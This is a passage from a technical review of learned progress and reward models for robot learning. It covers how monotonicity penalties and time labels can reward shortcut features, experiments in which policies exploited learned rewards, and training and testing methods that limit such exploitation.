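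For episodes of fixed length, the designer can use the score as the reward, provided that the task stays completed and the score stays high until the end. This rewards the policy for succeeding early and staying in the successful state. It doesn't matter whether the rewards are positive or negative, so a learned cost that is never negative also works. If the robot has to move on after succeeding, it is safer to use changes in the score as the reward, since they do not reward staying in one place.

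For tasks that end early, the best choice is potential-based shaping added to a separate reward for success. This requires a reliable success detector, a frozen score, and a potential of zero at every true end of an episode. Without a success detector, the designer can reward each change in the score without clipping it and keep the final score in the sum. Waiting just short of the goal then earns almost as much as finishing, so the score near the goal needs particular care.

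For continuing tasks, potential-based shaping with a discount and a bounded score keeps its guarantee without treating endings specially, but it can't replace the task reward. When a robot packs one parcel after another, its score rises from 0 to 1 and drops back to 0 for each new parcel, so the changes cancel even if the robot works perfectly. The designer has to add a reward for each parcel packed. If the task is to keep a pole upright or a cup level, the reward should measure that condition directly at every step.

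## How the penalty can reward the wrong signal

The calculations in the previous section assumed that the learned score measures progress. A score that rises along every demonstration may instead follow a shortcut feature, such as elapsed time or the arm's position, which changes steadily while the expert works but is not the achievement itself. The monotonicity penalty can't distinguish a shortcut from the achievement because it applies only to demonstrations, where both rise. Progress models that learn only from the order of frames have the same weakness.

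### Two features that rise together

In the door task, let $x$ be the door's angle and $y$ the arm's position along the arc of the handle, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the expert holds the handle throughout, $x = y$ at every step of every demonstration. Suppose the learned reward is

$$r = a x + b y, \qquad a + b = 1.$$

Along a demonstration, this reward equals $x$ for any weights. The hinge, the smoothness term, the ranking loss and the error on time labels depend only on the reward along demonstrations, so none of them changes with $a$. The rewards differ only on behaviour that the demonstrations leave out.

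| $a$ | $b$ | Expert opens the door | Arm sweeps through empty air | Robot's other arm opens the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, an arm moving through empty air collects 80% of the top reward. In the last row, the sweep earns more than the expert, and opening the door in another way earns a negative reward, yet the score still rises perfectly along the demonstrations.

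The demonstrations don't determine the weights, so the weights depend on incidental details of training. Suppose a linear model starts with both weights at zero and receives the arm's position on a scale from 0 to 2, twice the door's. Each gradient step changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so the arm's weight grows twice as fast as the door's, and it also multiplies a number twice as large. The arm therefore contributes four times as much to the score as the door, 0.8 compared with 0.2. A network that learns from images may similarly favour a large moving arm over a narrow gap, though its behaviour is harder to predict.

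A positive margin can even favour the shortcut. Suppose the arm starts some distance from the door and moves steadily for 100 steps, while the door stays shut for the first 40 and opens over the remaining 60. A reward based only on the door's angle is flat for the first 40 steps, so it violates any positive margin. During those steps, only the arm's position can raise the reward, by $0.01b$ per step, so $b$ must be at least 0.5 to satisfy a margin of 0.005. If the whole score runs from 0 to 1, an arm that makes the same movement without opening the door then scores at least 0.5.

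Training can favor a shortcut even if it scores lower than the real task. Suppose the policy's reward is the total rise in the score, and a pull on the handle either opens the door for a reward of 1 or fails at once for a reward of 0. If the sweep's reward is $b = 0.8$, it has the higher average reward until 80% of pulls succeed. Early in training, a robot's success rate is usually far lower. Potential-based shaping with a separate success reward avoids this bias toward the shortcut if the final potential is zero.

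A policy trained on a wrong reward can still perform well. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted rewards to the true reward on transitions from an expert's rollouts. In simple grid worlds, the learned reward differed significantly from the true one, but policies trained on either had almost identical returns in two of the worlds. According to the paper, such results are partly due to luck, and a reward that relies on a spurious correlation can fail badly in a new environment.

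### Correct signals that the penalty suppresses

The penalty can also make a correct reward worse. For example, the ideal reward for putting a plate in a rack might be 1 for a secure grasp at step 30, 1 for releasing the plate in the rack at step 100, and 0 otherwise. With a zero margin, the drop after the grasp adds 1 to the hinge penalty, so a gradient step lowers the reward for the grasp and raises the reward for the next step. To eliminate the penalty while keeping the grasp's reward at 1, every later step must have a reward of at least 1, even when the arm is just carrying the plate. With a margin of 0.01, the reward at the last step must be at least 1.7.

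If the score is meant as a value, it can keep the increase from the grasp, but a margin still limits the size of that increase. On a scale from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.008 over 100 rises uses up 0.8 of the range, so the grasp can add at most about 0.2 more than an ordinary step, even if it is the only difficult part of the task. Labels based on elapsed time remove the difference completely, because every step adds 0.01.

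The penalty can also discourage the right signal when a task requires a step back. Some latches release only when the robot pushes the door inwards before pulling it. The door's angle then falls from 0 to, say, −0.05 during a correct demonstration, so the penalty applies to a reward based on the angle. The network can avoid the penalty by relying on something that keeps rising, such as the arm's progress through the sequence of movements.

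The demonstrations may also lack backward steps that the policy needs. A robot that misses a handle has to withdraw its hand and try again, and the withdrawal looks much like a demonstration played backwards. TimeRewarder trains on pairs of frames in reverse order and gives them negative labels, so it may count the withdrawal as lost progress. If the reward is the change in the score, a successful second attempt recovers the loss, apart from the effect of discounting, but if the reward is the score itself, the policy receives less reward at every step of the withdrawal.

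Liang and colleagues describe this error for scores based on distance to a goal, which may count a retraction before a new grasp as lost progress. A model trained on time can make the opposite error and credit the retraction even when it serves no purpose. In Liang and colleagues' tests on real robot videos, the median specialised reward model predicted a fall on a quarter of the one-second intervals in which the task advanced. That figure includes all false alarms, so it does not show how often necessary retractions cause them.

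### Errors in elapsed-time labels

Zhao and colleagues explain how labels based on elapsed time can mislead, both within a recording and between recordings. If frame $t$ of a recording with $T$ frames has the label $t/T$, the label rises by $H/T$ over any $H$ frames. With $T = 600$ and a horizon of $H = 30$, it rises by 0.05 whether the robot is smoothing a shirt or letting it slip and wrinkle again.

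In a recording of 300 frames, the same horizon gives 0.10. The two values differ only because the recordings differ in length. Some training methods rank frames by how much progress follows them and mark the top 20% as good examples. With raw time labels, they would choose the frames of the shortest recordings, including any mistakes in them.

Differences in pace also give the same state conflicting labels. The careful expert grips the door handle 0.6 of the way through the recording, while the quick one does so at 0.3. If the careful expert's recordings all happen to show blue doors, a model can remove the resulting error by using the colour, so the loss is lower when the model relies on a feature that has nothing to do with opening the door. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models may pick up appearance, texture or execution speed in this way, but they did not test it.

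The hinge with a zero margin avoids the conflict between recordings, but it still requires the reward not to fall during a slip.

### Wrong scores on failed attempts

Liu and colleagues tested whether progress models can tell when a robot is only imitating the right motion. They trained the models on videos of successful attempts at simulated tasks, then scored one successful and one failed rollout from each of two tasks. In the failed window-opening rollout, the robot imitates the opening motion without touching the handle. In the failed basketball rollout, it grasps the ball but never lifts it.

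The comparison covered TimeRewarder, Rank2Reward, VIP and PROGRESSOR, which all learn from the order of frames in videos. VIP scores each frame by its estimated distance from a goal image, and PROGRESSOR estimates where a frame lies between a start and a goal.

| Model | Window: motion without contact | Basketball: grasp without a lift |
|---|---|---|
| VIP | Mistakes the motion for progress | Ignores the partial progress |
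| Rank2Reward | Mistakes the motion for progress | Credits the grasp and separates it from success |
| PROGRESSOR | Gives spurious early spikes | Reaches its maximum after the grasp |
| TimeRewarder | Rises only when the robot really moves the window | Credits the grasp and separates it from success |

Time order alone therefore doesn't determine which feature a model learns. But the test is weak evidence that TimeRewarder avoids shortcuts in general. Liu and colleagues, who developed TimeRewarder, ran the comparison and chose a single failed rollout per task. Their score curves are also hard to compare, because two of the models produce cumulative values and the other two produce rewards per step.

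In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found similar errors on real robots. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models tested kept giving high scores. In another, the robot spilled some nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and at least two of the models raised their scores during the spill. One of these was ReWiND, which learns from time labels and from copies of successful recordings altered to stand in for failures.

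Tian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings of robot attempts with human rankings. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on picking and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% on using tools, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers summed each model's scores over an attempt, which can favour longer attempts and may account for some of the errors.

These tests all score finished attempts, and no policy was trained on the scores. They show that a model can reward the wrong thing, but not that training on the scores would produce more imitated motions or spills.

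### When sampled trajectories remove a shortcut

The 2016 penalty is added to a maximum-entropy loss that compares demonstrations with the policy's rollouts. That comparison could remove a shortcut that the penalty leaves in place, depending on what the policy has tried and whether the network's inputs can distinguish the shortcut from achieving the task.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the reward scores only the final state of each trajectory. A gradient step then changes $a$ in proportion to the average door angle in the demonstrations minus the average in the samples. It changes $b$ in the same way, using the arm's position. The table gives these differences, with every sample weighted equally.

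| Samples | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Arm stays at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Half stay at the start, half sweep through empty air | 1 | 0.5 |
| All sweep through empty air | 1 | 0 |
| All open the door | 0 | 0 |

While the robot stays at the start, both weights grow equally and the comparison can't distinguish the door from the arm. Once the policy produces empty sweeps, the comparison works as intended and $a$ grows faster than $b$. If $a$ rises from 0.2 to 3.2 while $b$ stays at 0.8, the score for a sweep drops from 80% to 20% of the score for a real opening.

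In the last row, the policy opens the door every time, so the fitting stops and any remaining weight on the arm stays in the reward. This doesn't harm the current policy, but a new policy trained from scratch with this reward may learn the sweep before it learns to grip the handle.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained new policies on finished rewards. They had learned these rewards, without a monotonicity penalty, from comparisons between pieces of behaviour, labelled by a program with access to the true reward. In a simulated running task, the first policy trained during reward learning for between 1 and 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. More training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse.

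They suggest that a better first policy supplies mostly good behaviour for comparison, so the reward gets little training on the poor behaviour that a new policy starts with. A small environment with two rooms shows the mechanism more clearly. The first policy rarely visited one of the rooms, and the learned reward sometimes wrongly gave that room high scores. Some of the new policies went there as a result.

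Performance on almond pouring dropped when *Guided Cost Learning* reused a cost function it had already learned. The drop fits this pattern, but the difficulty of locating the cup could also explain it.

A correction may also fail when training continues for longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on rewards that it had repaired with feedback. The policies performed near-optimally in all three environments in this test, but in one of them, a simulation of blood glucose control, performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair.

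Frozen progress models lack this comparison with rollouts. Reversed recordings can't replace it in the door example, because the door and the arm also move together when the recording runs backwards. They do help with some other failures. Liu and colleagues report that policies did much worse on two tasks with frequent failed grasps when TimeRewarder was trained without backward pairs. *ProgAgent* (2026) reports that unsupervised progress models are prone to false positives on familiar-looking states that the policy has not explored, and it adds a correction during online training.

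### Policies that exploited a learned reward

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) documents policies that learned to exploit visual reward models. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer when the drawer above it was already partly open. Before reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it opened the upper drawer further without completing the task. The table shows how these rates changed with training, in percentage points.

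| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B's grade for the attempt | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's progress score, with a cost per step | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The policy, task and training method were the same in every row, so the learned rewards caused the additional errors. Only the last row uses a progress score. In those runs, episodes also ended when Robometer's success probability exceeded 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the probability exceeded 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of successes, so the rule for ending episodes may explain part of the result.

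In these experiments, the policy exploited the movement of the wrong drawer, which looks like progress on the task. It did not exploit elapsed time, and the experiments did not involve the 2016 penalty. Robometer also learns from failed attempts and from comparisons between attempts, so the failure can't be attributed to the ordering assumption alone.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a model of training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. In this model, the probability of each trajectory $\tau$ changes from $\pi_0(\tau)$ to

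$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the trajectory's reward and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. When training is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. Robometer's average success probability was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and only 0.32 over all attempts. Both outcomes therefore became more common, although successes scored slightly higher. The empty sweep in the door example works in the same way, since it only has to score higher than the robot's usual failures.

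A second task is closer to the arm-position example. The robot had to stack a bright red cube rather than a similar decoy, and its initial policy chose a cube by position. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from the second position, whichever cube it was. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when the decoy was in that position, and eliminated them when the two cubes were swapped.

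The drawer errors also appeared on a real robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on it without further training, with 120 trials per reward. The wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the initial policy, 10.0% after training on task completion and 24.2% after training on Robometer's success probability. The two trained groups differed by 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25. Success also rose with Robometer, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so someone who tracked only the success rate would have missed the exploitation.

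## Training changes that limit exploitation

In the drawer experiments, the reward model stayed fixed, and the policy learned behaviour that the model scored too highly. A designer can reduce this risk by keeping the policy near states the expert visited, by including setbacks in the model's training data, or by correcting the time labels before training. These methods come from papers on progress models, none of which tests them with the 2016 penalty.

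### Keeping the policy near the demonstrations

A ranking score fitted only to expert frames can be wrong by any amount elsewhere. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the policy for visiting states that are rare in the demonstrations. Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the frequency with which the policy visits state $s$, $d^e(s)$ the expert's frequency, and $p(s)$ the progress score from the frame-ranking loss. The policy maximises

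$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\left[\log p(s)\right] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi, d^e),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\,(d^\pi(s)/d^e(s))$ over the states the policy visits. It is zero if the two sets of frequencies match, and it grows when the policy spends time where the expert rarely went.

Both terms are averages over the same states, so they combine into one:

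$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\left[\log p(s) + \alpha \log\frac{d^e(s)}{d^\pi(s)}\right].$$

Nobody can compute these frequencies directly for camera images, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. Suppose a network $D$ receives equal numbers of expert and policy states and learns to output the probability that a state came from the expert. The best possible output is $d^e/(d^e+d^\pi)$, so $D/(1-D)$ equals $d^e/d^\pi$. The reward for each state is then

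$$\hat r(s) = \log p(s) + \alpha\left[\log D(s) - \log(1-D(s))\right].$$

Partway through the derivation, the paper also gives a reward without the logarithm. The version above follows from the objective and is the one to implement.

In the door example, the ranking score might be 0.9 for an empty gripper at the end of its arc and 0.7 for a half-open door with the gripper on the handle. With the ranking score alone, the rewards are −0.11 and −0.36, so the empty gripper earns the higher reward. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.05 to the empty gripper and 0.5 to the half-open door, and $\alpha$ is 1, the rewards become −3.05 for the empty gripper and −0.36 for the half-open door.

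The ranking network can be fitted in advance, but the classifier has to keep learning while the policy trains. The classifier's examples of policy states come from a store of all attempts so far. This departs slightly from the derivation, which assumes states from the current policy, but it keeps old mistakes in the classifier's training data.

In the maze with two walls, the ranking score alone was too high in places no expert had visited. The classifier at first mostly favoured the right half of the maze, probably because the untrained policy had rarely reached it. As the policy explored, the classifier got better at separating the demonstrated paths from everything else, and the combined reward then fell in the places the ranking score had overrated. The correction therefore depends on the policy first trying some of the wrong places.

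Yang and colleagues also compared the methods on eight simulated tabletop tasks, with three runs each. One alternative was an ablation that used the ranking score without the classifier. The full method clearly did best on four tasks: hammering, drawer opening, button pressing and assembly. It was about level with the best alternative on reaching and door closing, and worse on pushing and door opening. The paper shows the ablation results only as learning curves and doesn't quantify the classifier's contribution.

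On a real robot arm, the comparison was with GAIL, which uses a classifier without a ranking score.

| Task | Measure | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance from the goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing | Final distance from the goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Sweeping | Objects left unswept | 0% | 60% |
| Pushing around an obstacle | Steps needed to learn | 4,391 | Failed |
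| Opening a drawer | Steps needed to learn | 6,079 | Failed |
| Drawing | Steps needed to learn | 79 | Failed |

These results show that a ranking score helps a classifier. Only the maze and the simulated ablation provide evidence on whether a classifier stops a policy from exploiting a ranking score.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier is sensitive to background changes and that this kind of training is hard to keep stable. If the lighting changes between the demonstrations and the rollouts, the classifier can separate them by brightness. It might then give every rollout state a probability of 0.01. This would lower every reward by about 4.6, and the classifier would no longer distinguish an empty sweep from an opening. If episodes can end early, a large negative reward per step also encourages the robot to fail quickly.

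The penalty also discourages good solutions that the expert didn't use, such as opening the door with the other arm. Because the combined reward changes with the classifier during training, the classical guarantee for potential-based shaping does not cover it. The full loss from *Guided Cost Learning* already compares demonstrations with rollouts, so a designer who uses it has less need for a separate classifier.

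### Playing successful recordings backwards

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates artificial setbacks from successful recordings by playing a recording forward to a random frame $i$ and then backwards for a random number of frames. If the recording has $T$ frames, frame $t$ has the label $t/T$ on the way forward, and the $t$-th reversed frame has the label $(i-t)/T$. For example, if a 100-frame recording plays forward to frame 60 and then backwards for 20 frames, the labels rise to 0.6 and fall back to 0.4. If the reversal starts just after the robot grasps a cup, the clip looks as if the robot lost its grip.

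The same model's network reads a sequence of frames. If it received each frame's position, it could predict progress from elapsed time alone, so Zhang and colleagues mark only the first frame's position.

They tested both choices on 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training data. For each task, they collected two failures, two near-successes and two successes from a policy at different points in its training, and checked whether the model's average scores ranked the three groups correctly. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's scores and time for the demonstrations, and between its scores and the correct order for the policy's attempts.

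| Model | Training demonstrations | Demonstrations of new tasks | Order of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReWiND | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| No reversed clips | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Positions given for all frames | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The model that received every frame's position correlated more strongly with time in new demonstrations but was worse at ranking attempts, so choosing between the models by that correlation would have meant picking the wrong one.

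*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines reversed clips with stage-based labels. Annotators mark where each stage begins and ends, and each stage takes up a fixed part of the scale, equal to its average share of recording time. If three stages take up 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, a frame halfway through the second stage gets the label $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, however long the recording is. With plain time labels, a fully flattened T-shirt could have any label between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took. One network predicts the stage and another predicts progress within it.

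Chen and colleagues excluded recordings with serious mistakes from training, so almost all the model's examples of falling progress were reversed clips. They tested it on 12 successful, 12 partly successful and 12 failed robot attempts at each of two tasks. The middle three columns show how many attempts of each kind the model classified correctly.

| Task and model | Successes | Partial successes | Failures | Squared error on demonstrations |
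|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt folding, SARM | 12 | 11 | 12 | 0.009 |
| T-shirt folding, no reversed clips | 12 | 9 | 9 | 0.008 |
| Dish unloading, SARM | 10 | 9 | 11 | 0.013 |
| Dish unloading, no reversed clips | 12 | 7 | 8 | 0.013 |

Reversed clips improved the recognition of failures on both tasks and barely changed the error on demonstrations. The comparison also included Video-Language Critic, whose loss contains the closest later version of the 2016 penalty. On both tasks, it classified all 12 successes correctly and all 24 other attempts wrongly. Chen and colleagues call it excessively optimistic. They trained it on their own demonstrations, so its training data probably lacked the failed attempts that its developers use as negative examples.

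REDS, another model in the T-shirt comparison, has its own monotonicity regulariser. Its published overall score of 0.16 is inconsistent with its class counts, which work out to 0.50, so the results are weak evidence about the regulariser's effect.

There are two objections to reversed video. The first is that it may show physically impossible events, such as spilled liquid returning to a cup. Zhang and colleagues reply that such clips should do no harm, because the robot will never produce them when the model is in use. That reply doesn't answer the second objection, which is that reversed video may lack data on real failures. Wang and colleagues say that reversal doesn't necessarily reproduce how real mistakes and recoveries unfold, and *Event2Reward* adds that it can't create a failure state that is absent from the demonstrations. For example, a dropped cup may roll under the table, but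 a reversed video of a lift only shows the gripper lowering the cup.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with the complete ReWiND model. On eight new simulated tasks, success after 100,000 steps was 79%, averaged over the middle half of runs, compared with about 40% for Video-Language Critic. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%, with a person supplying the success signal and resetting the scene. The test without reversed clips only scored recorded attempts, so it doesn't show that the clips caused the gain in policy success.

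ReWiND's reward is the progress score itself plus a bonus for success, and the episode ends when the robot succeeds. As in the plate example, waiting near the goal can earn more reward than finishing unless the bonus is large enough. This incentive would remain even if the model detected every setback.

In the *SARM* experiments on T-shirt folding, the policy learned by imitating demonstrations, with more weight given to the parts where SARM's model predicted progress. It folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8, compared with 6 and 3 when ReWiND's model set the weights, and 1 and 0 without weights. An imitation policy doesn't search for high scores, so these experiments don't test whether it would exploit the model. Chen and colleagues also report an improvement from reinforcement learning on a simulated pick-and-place task.

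SARM's main drawback is that it needs stage labels, which covered 700 T-shirt recordings. *SARM2* (2026) describes a successor that avoids labelling each new task by sorting segments of any task into 22 general classes of action.

### Training on real mistakes

REMORA, the progress estimator that Wang and colleagues trained on ReSTEP, learns from targets that fall during marked mistakes. Suppose the target is at $v$ when a mistake of $L$ frames begins, and had been rising by $u$ per frame. During the mistake it falls by

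$$\beta = \min\left(u, \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

per frame. If the stage has $n$ frames left after the mistake and should end at $B$, the target then rises by

$$u' = \frac{B - (v - \beta L)}{n}$$

per frame. In the earlier example, a mistake lowered the target from 0.5 to 0.39. If the stage should end at 0.7 after another 100 frames, the target then rises by 0.0031 per frame, compared with 0.002 before the mistake. The faster recovery gives the robot no incentive to make mistakes as long as its reward also counts the falls.

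REMORA keeps a memory of earlier images, which helps when two stages look alike. For each frame, it predicts probabilities for 201 progress values and selects the peak closest to its previous estimate. It doesn't average them because if the image could belong to either 0.2 or 0.8, the average would be 0.5, which fits neither stage.

The table compares it with SARM on recordings held out from training. The rank correlation is with the targets, including where they fall, rather than with time.

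| Task | Test recordings with a mistake | Average error, REMORA | Average error, SARM | Rank correlation, REMORA | Rank correlation, SARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 1 of 196 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | 25 of 120 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.959 | 0.978 |

REMORA clearly outperformed SARM on parcels, where there were almost no mistakes. On bottles, its error was only about 5% lower, and SARM ordered the frames better. Both models trained on the same falling targets, so the comparison tests the network designs and can't show whether falling targets are better than rising ones. The averages also cover whole recordings, which are mostly ordinary progress. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores.

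Falling targets need a number for every frame, but nobody can measure how much progress is lost when a cup is dropped. *Event2Reward* uses only comparisons from annotators, who mark an event, a reference moment before it and, if the robot recovers, the moment it has restored the earlier state.

| Event | Example | What the loss requires of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Repeated attempts leave a bowl outside the stack | Within 0.02 of the reference |
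| Loss and recovery | A fruit falls from the gripper and the robot picks it up again | During the loss, normally at least 0.1 below both the reference and the recovered state |
| No further progress | The robot holds a roll of tape outside a drawer until the recording ends | No higher than the reference |
| Loss without recovery | A shoe slips and stays outside the box | At least 0.1 below the reference |

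The labels depend on what happens to the objects rather than how the arm moves. A missed grasp counts as a loss only if the robot had already grasped the object, and new movement counts as recovery only if it restores what was lost.

The loss is a squared hinge like the one in the 2016 penalty, but here a positive margin requires the score to be lower. For a loss without recovery, it is

$$\left[\max(0,\; p_t - p_a + 0.1)\right]^2,$$

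where $p_t$ is the score after the loss and $p_a$ the score at the reference. If the scores are 0.55 and 0.5, the loss is 0.0225, and it disappears once $p_t$ is 0.4 or lower. The gradient of this term changes only $p_t$, because otherwise training could satisfy the comparison by raising the reference. Successful recordings without marked events keep ordinary time labels, which set the overall scale.

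The event labels cover almost 100,000 robot recordings, of which 72,592 remained after filtering. The model trains on these recordings in a separate stage, after pretraining with time labels on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and videos of people handling objects. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, located possible events and then refined them using more frames. People labelled the retained recordings without seeing the machine's labels. For the 8,146 recordings from one source, the human and machine labels agreed on the main category 87.6% of the time. Third reviewers examined 1,370 recordings with conflicts or missing information, and supported the human labels in 1,079 of them and the machine's in 230. An audit of 800 recordings without conflicts found 26 that needed corrections, so labels that agreed were usually but not always correct.

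An ablation on four simulated tasks measured what the comparisons add when a policy trains on the score. All models started from the same checkpoint, and each model had five runs per task. Success rates are averaged over all of training, so they also reflect how fast the policy learned.

| Training signal for the reward model | Average success |
|---|---|
| Time labels only | 19.6% |
| Time labels and preferences between whole attempts | 19.4% |
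| Time labels, with half the clips from event recordings but no comparison loss | 19.1% |
| Time labels and comparisons within attempts | 36.7% |

The third row shows that the change in sampling didn't cause the gain. Preferences from the same additional recordings didn't help. A preference for a successful attempt over a failed one doesn't identify when the failed attempt went wrong.

On held-out recordings of losses without recovery, the model satisfied only 54% of the labelled comparisons, compared with 42% for time labels alone. A policy could therefore still earn positive rewards for many actions that undo work.

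The large labelled collection may not be essential. When the model was adapted with about 20 recordings per task, the extra training on the collection raised average success over training from 29.7% to 33.1%. With four recordings per task, the increase was from 27.2% to 31.3%. On the real robots, the adaptation data for each task included five flawed recordings, and marking their events took about a minute of human work. For a designer with one task, labelling a few flawed attempts is probably the easier way to start.

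### Correcting time labels

UR-VC corrects time labels without human annotation or training. When the same physical state occurs in many recordings, its time label varies with each expert's pace and mistakes. Zhao and colleagues treat the label from recording $e$ as $g^{(e)} = p + \varepsilon_e$, where $p$ is the real progress and $\varepsilon_e$ is the timing error. Averaging the labels from independent recordings reduces the error.

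For each frame, the method goes through four steps:

1. A pretrained image network turns the frame into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists.
2. In every other recording, the method looks for the most similar frame among those whose time label is within 0.3 of the original.
3. It discards matches with a similarity below 0.90.
4. It replaces the frame's label with the average label of the remaining matches, at most one from each recording.

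For example, a slip might wrinkle a shirt again in a frame with a time label of 0.60. If shirts in a similar condition appear at 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48 in three other recordings, the corrected label is 0.45. The method takes only one match per recording because neighbouring frames share the same timing error, so averaging them would not reduce it.

With 150 cloth-folding recordings, 98% of frames matched a frame in another recording with a similarity of at least 0.90. Raising the threshold to 0.955 reduced this to 69.9%. More recordings made the corrected labels smoother, and they were about a third less rough with around 10,000 recordings than with 50.

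A frame with no match keeps its original time label, so an unusual mistake may keep the rising label that the method is supposed to correct. Matching by visual similarity can also pair the wrong frames when two stages look the same. The limit of 0.3 prevents the largest mismatches, but it also prevents the method from recording a setback that undoes more than 0.3 of the task.

To test the labels on a robot, Zhao and colleagues marked the 20% of frames with the largest predicted improvement over a short horizon. They added the words "advantage: positive" to the instruction for those frames, trained a policy to imitate the recordings, and included the same words in the instruction when they ran it. The policy folded the garment in 142 of 180 trials, compared with 131 for a policy trained without the marks.

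The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +15 if the trials are independent. Of the 11 additional successes, 8 came from one of the six table coverings. Each labelling scheme also had only one trained policy. More seriously, the baseline used no progress labels, so a fair test of the correction would need a third policy trained with uncorrected time labels. The experiment also used imitation, so it doesn't show whether a policy optimized for high scores would exploit the corrected labels.

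### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Extra data | What a policy could still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | High scores in places the expert never visited | Rollouts throughout training | States the classifier can't tell from the expert's |
| Reversed clips | Scores that keep rising when the robot undoes its work | None | Failures that look different from a success played backwards, such as the empty sweep |
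| Falling targets | Rising labels during real mistakes | Stage boundaries and marked mistakes | Mistakes that never occur in the recordings |
| Event comparisons | Rising scores during stalls, losses and waiting | Flawed or failed attempts with marked events | Failures outside the labelled set, and comparisons the model gets wrong |
| Averaged time labels | Differences in pace, and rising labels during slips | Many recordings of the same task | Any shortcut that rises in all recordings, and rare mistakes without a match |

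In the door example, the classifier and event comparisons on recorded sweeps help against the empty sweep. Reversed clips and averaged labels don't help, because they use only recordings in which the arm and the door move together. A designer who sees a particular exploit in the rollouts can label some of those attempts and refit the model before the next round of policy training.

The methods were also tested in different ways. Rank2Reward, ReWiND and Event2Reward all have results from reinforcement learning, but only the Event2Reward ablation gives figures for policies trained with and without the change in question. The evidence that reversed clips help in ReWiND and SARM comes from scoring recorded attempts, as do all of REMORA's results. UR-VC's robot result and SARM's T-shirt results come from imitation learning. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that an accurate progress estimator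 may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot, and that a reward can improve a policy without tracking progress faithfully. As in the drawer experiments, success rates don't show how often a policy exploited its reward.

A designer can use the event labels with the 2016 penalty by making a small change to the loss. On steps marked as a stall, the designer omits the hinge. On steps where the robot loses something it had achieved, the designer reverses the sign of the cost difference, so that the penalty applies unless the cost rises. The original penalty applies only to demonstrations, but the reversed hinge can also be applied to rollouts where such steps are marked. This would give the network examples in which the arm keeps moving while the cost has to rise, but it is untested.

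## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

The usual test for a progress model is whether its scores rise over time, but a model that tracked only elapsed time would pass perfectly. Before training a policy on a learned reward, a designer therefore needs to test the reward on recordings in which time passes without progress on the task. Once training starts, the designer also needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the reward.

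### Value-order correlation and its blind spot

Value-order correlation is the rank correlation between a model's scores and the time order of the frames. It ranges from −1, when later frames always score lower, to 1, when they always score higher. Suppose a model gives five frames of a successful recording the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Their ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, so they differ from the time order by 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0. With $d_i$ for these differences and $n$ frames without ties, the correlation is

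$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 2}{5\times 24} = 0.9.$$

Swapping two neighbours lowers the result by 0.1 here, but by about 0.00001 in a recording of 100 frames. Short dips therefore barely change the result in long recordings.

Suppose the model ignores the images and outputs the fraction of time elapsed. Later frames always score higher, so the correlation is exactly 1 on successes and failures alike, even if the robot never touches anything. If a robot spends 95 frames putting a plate in a rack and then knocks it out, a score that correctly rises for 95 frames and is zero for the last five has a correlation of only 0.71, so selecting a model by correlation would favor the one that ignores the images.

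REMORA's correlations don't have this blind spot, because they compare its scores with targets that can fall.

### How far real models beat a clock

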